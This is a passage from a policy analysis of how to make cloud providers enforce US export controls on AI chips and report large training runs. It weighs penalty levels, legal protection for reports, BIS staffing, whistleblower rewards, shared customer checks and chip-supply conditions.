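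The proposed ECRA Penalty Increase Act would raise these limits to $1.2 million and four times the value. The Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025) argues that penalties should match the scale of the threat. Senators John Kennedy and Andy Kim have introduced a Senate version, according to the Office of Senator John Kennedy's *Kennedy, Kim introduce bipartisan bill to strengthen penalties for illegal exports*. For a provider with a 40% margin, the maximum fine currently outweighs the profit if the chance of detection is above 20%. The bill would lower that threshold to 10%.

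That calculation assumes that BIS imposes the maximum penalty, which it did not do to Seagate in 2023. BIS has since become tougher. In February 2026 it obtained $252 million from Applied Materials, a chip equipment maker, which Peters said was the statutory maximum. Total BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony by bureau head Kessler (2026).

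Small firms have the best reason to object, because a $1.2 million fine is trivial for Amazon but could close a web host that misjudged one customer. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that official training and outreach, which help companies avoid mistakes, have slowed while fines have risen.

Lawmakers could instead base fines on a company's total revenue, which would be fairer to small firms but would put the most pressure on the companies that need it least. Amazon's sales are about $800 billion a year, so a 1% fine would be $8 billion. CoreWeave, at its late-2025 rate, would pay about $56 million. With a 20% chance of detection, Amazon's expected fine would be $1.6 billion, while CoreWeave's would be $11 million, less than the profit on our $20 million customer. The fine would be far larger than necessary for Amazon, which can most easily refuse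 a customer, and too small for CoreWeave, which depends on each contract. Setting the fine at a share of total revenue or a multiple of the contract, whichever is higher, would avoid some of this problem.

### Protection for reports and refusals

Cloud providers lack the legal protection that American banks have when they report a customer. The whistleblower bills before Congress would protect employees who report violations, but not their employers.

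Legal protection could matter more for training-run reports than for refusals. A provider that files a report normally keeps the customer, so legal risk may be most of the cost, whereas refusing a customer also means losing the profit. If the fine for a missing report is $10 million and the chance of detection is 20%, the expected penalty is $2 million. If filing costs $800,000 in lost goodwill and $1.5 million in expected legal claims, the total is $2.3 million, and a provider that looks only at profit won't report. Legal protection that removed those claims would cut the cost to $800,000, so the provider would report.

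To protect such reports, Congress would have to amend the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers can tell the government about customers. Privacy groups could reasonably fear that an exception written for a few AI companies would later cover everyone. Congress could reduce that risk by letting providers report only a customer's name, chip-hours and dates, and only for customers above a high threshold.

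A provider that cannot be sued for refusing a customer has less reason to investigate before it cancels a contract. It might also claim to suspect a customer's owner when it really wants to rent the chips to someone who pays more. That temptation would be strong in a shortage, when new customers pay 20% more than old ones. The law could protect a refusal only if the provider recorded its evidence and gave the customer a chance to answer.

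### Outside examiners and the staff at BIS

Examiners inside a provider could compare its largest contracts with its ownership records and bills. They would raise the chance of detection, and would be less likely than a distant regulator to believe a provider that said it didn't know its main customer. Bank examiners are the obvious model, though HSBC and TD Bank both failed to stop money laundering under their supervision. Amodei has proposed something similar for AI developers, but not for the cloud providers they rent from.

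BIS has few people to spare for this. Its enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million in fiscal 2026, roughly what AWS earns in operating profit in 15 hours. Only 25 of its officials were stationed abroad, and Kessler told Congress that they had more cases and leads than they could handle. For fiscal 2027 the bureau asked for $301 million for enforcement and 669 positions, 65 of them abroad. Its total budget would grow from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

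That request works out at about $480,000 for each new enforcement position. Commerce's 2024 estimate of how many providers its rule would cover had a low end of 25. Placing two examiners at each of 25 providers would cost about $24 million a year at that rate. The money is modest, but the 50 examiners would equal a sixth of the current enforcement staff. GAO found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan, so it isn't clear how the bureau would recruit people who understand both export law and data centers.

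Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In fiscal 2025 the enforcement unit cost $87 million and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, by Peters's figures. But this income depends on a few large cases, and it should fall if companies start obeying the law, which might make a successful examiner look like a waste of money.

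Foreign data centers are harder to inspect. BIS cannot inspect a Malaysian company at will, although it could make access a condition of a license. The proposed Chip Security Act lists "periodic on-site audits" among the ways to check that exported chips have not been diverted. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, or the operator can hide the evidence. The objection is even stronger for remote access, because an operator could switch a customer to another site in far less time than the weeks it takes to move 36,000 chips. Examiners would therefore need to check old billing records as well as the machines.

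More staff would not help if their superiors blocked the cases. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, published in December 2026, reports insiders' allegations that cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI. Commerce and the Justice Department had disputed earlier reporting about the Megaspeed investigation. If providers believe the allegations, they will assume a lower chance of detection than they would infer from the staffing figures.

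### Rewards for whistleblowers

A provider's own employees can often prove what it knew about a customer. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations, using money from the fines. The Senate has passed it unanimously, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. A House committee approved a matching bill in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless one becomes law first.

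Under the bill, a whistleblower whose original information led to a fine of more than $1 million could receive 10% to 30% of it. People could report anonymously, and foreigners would qualify. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, supports the bill in its *Issue Brief*, arguing that BIS is "largely in the dark" about violations. The chipmaker TSMC made more than 2.9 million AI chip components that reached Huawei through front companies, and the breach was discovered only when an outside firm took a Huawei chip apart.

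In the comparison above, a whistleblower would receive $8 million to $24 million of an $80 million fine. Suppose 20 employees know that a customer has a prohibited owner, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling the government. The chance that at least one tells is 33%, and it rises to 56% if the reward doubles each person's chance to 4%. A provider could respond by telling fewer people. If only five knew, the chance would fall to 18%, but five people would struggle to run a contract for thousands of chips.

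Whistleblower rewards would work less well against small foreign operators, because the whistleblower gets nothing without a fine. IAPS acknowledges that BIS may be unable to collect fines from companies with no American presence, and that some could not afford an appropriate fine. The bill also covers only export violations, so it would not reward anyone for revealing an unreported training run.

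Businesses have worried that whistleblower programs encourage false claims and lead employees to bypass internal channels. The Semiconductor Industry Association has said its members already let staff report diversion anonymously. IAPS replies that internal channels offer much weaker incentives. It points to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose program has helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. In fiscal 2021, three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers had first tried to report internally.

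More tips would be of little use to investigators who already have too many. IAPS expects insiders to supply better evidence than BIS usually gets. That seems plausible for cloud contracts, because one employee with an invoice and an ownership document could save investigators months of work. The bill would also let BIS spend some of the fines on investigating reports, but the 60-day deadline could pull investigators away from stronger cases to answer weak ones.

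### Shared checks and lists

Ten providers may each ask the same customer for the same documents. A shared service could check the customer once and issue a certificate that every provider accepts. This would help small providers most, since they could pay per check instead of spending $1 million on their own system. It would also annoy honest customers less, which should reduce the main cost of checking large accounts, losing those customers.

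The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already keeps shared lists for chip manufacturing. Its January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), came after companies asked for clearer procedures. The lists name chip designers and packaging companies that officials have vetted as low-risk, according to Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Administration Regulations for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. If a designer is not approved or authorized, the factory must presume that the designer's advanced chips are restricted unless the factory can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways a factory can do so, according to Morrison Foerster.

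A similar list of cloud customers would give providers a simple answer and a good legal defense. But far more companies rent chips than design them, and BIS's licensing division is already busy. It had 218 employees for more than 30,000 license applications a year, or about 140 each, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*. A start-up could wait months for approval while its larger competitors, already on the list, rented the chips.

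Private companies could run the checks instead, but every provider would then make the same mistakes. If ten providers independently miss 10% of shell companies, a shell company that applies to all of them will probably fail at one, which might alert the others. If they all rely on one service that misses 10%, the shell company has a 10% chance of passing everywhere. A central store of passports and ownership records would also attract thieves, so the service should give providers only the result of each check, not copies of the documents.

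Providers would need the antitrust guidance that Egan and Heim recommended before they could also tell each other which customers they had refused. A shared list would stop those customers from moving to another provider, but an honest company listed by mistake could lose access everywhere, so companies would need a quick way to appeal.

### Chips as a condition

A growing operator may fear losing its chip supply more than a fine, and withholding chips doesn't require collecting money from a company in Malaysia. If BIS or Nvidia could withhold 10,000 H100s from an operator for a year, it would lose $258 million in rent at November's market rate, or about $103 million in profit at a 40% margin. With a 20% chance of detection, that threat would add about $21 million to the expected penalty, slightly more than the profit on our $20 million customer.

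The November rule and Nvidia's demand for customer lists already rely on this threat, though it would weaken in a glut. A government condition would at least be public and open to challenge, unlike Nvidia's spoken instructions.

Customers moving abroad would weaken chip conditions less than other designs, because foreign clouds need the same chips. But if the conditions became too strict, some operators might switch to Chinese chips. Heim and colleagues argued that many countries would need to adopt any oversight scheme, or AI work would move to places with weaker rules. Washington could use its influence over chip supply to press for wider adoption, but allies may resent rules they had no part in writing.

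Congress is considering new conditions, including location trackers on some chips. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes a Brookings Institution fellow who thinks lawmakers could add such measures to the annual defense bill, which President Trump would have to sign. The head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple would pass at up to 65%. Trackers would do little to make a cloud provider screen its customers, because they could show that a chip had left Malaysia for China but not that a Chinese company was renting it in Malaysia.

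### Fewer customers and fewer reports

Limiting the duties to very large customers answers several objections. Most web hosts would be unaffected, and people renting a small server would keep their privacy. Heim and colleagues expected little effect on competition, because their scheme would cover only customers whose work costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly with industry as training methods improved.

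A high threshold still leaves providers tempted to keep prohibited customers, because the duty then applies mainly to their most profitable customers, for whom the cost of checking hardly matters. A threshold therefore needs a credible penalty and rules for adding up linked accounts, or customers will split their work to stay below it.

A threshold is also the simplest protection against the "crying wolf" problem, since a small team could read the few reports it would produce. But if the threshold stayed at 10^26 FLOP while computing became cheaper, the number of reports could reach thousands. Legal protection would add to the problem because providers would lose almost nothing by filing needless reports.

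Regulators could then penalize useless reports. The SEC makes whistleblowers swear that their information is true and bans those who file frivolous claims. A ban makes no sense for a provider that the law requires to report, but a regulator could charge a small fee for reports with no reasonable basis or withdraw their legal protection. Even a fee of $10,000 per report would discourage a provider from reporting 5,000 ordinary customers, which would cost it $50 million, but would not affect its decision about whether to report a $200 million training run. The fee would have to stay well below the expected penalty for not reporting, or providers would not report customers they had honest doubts about.
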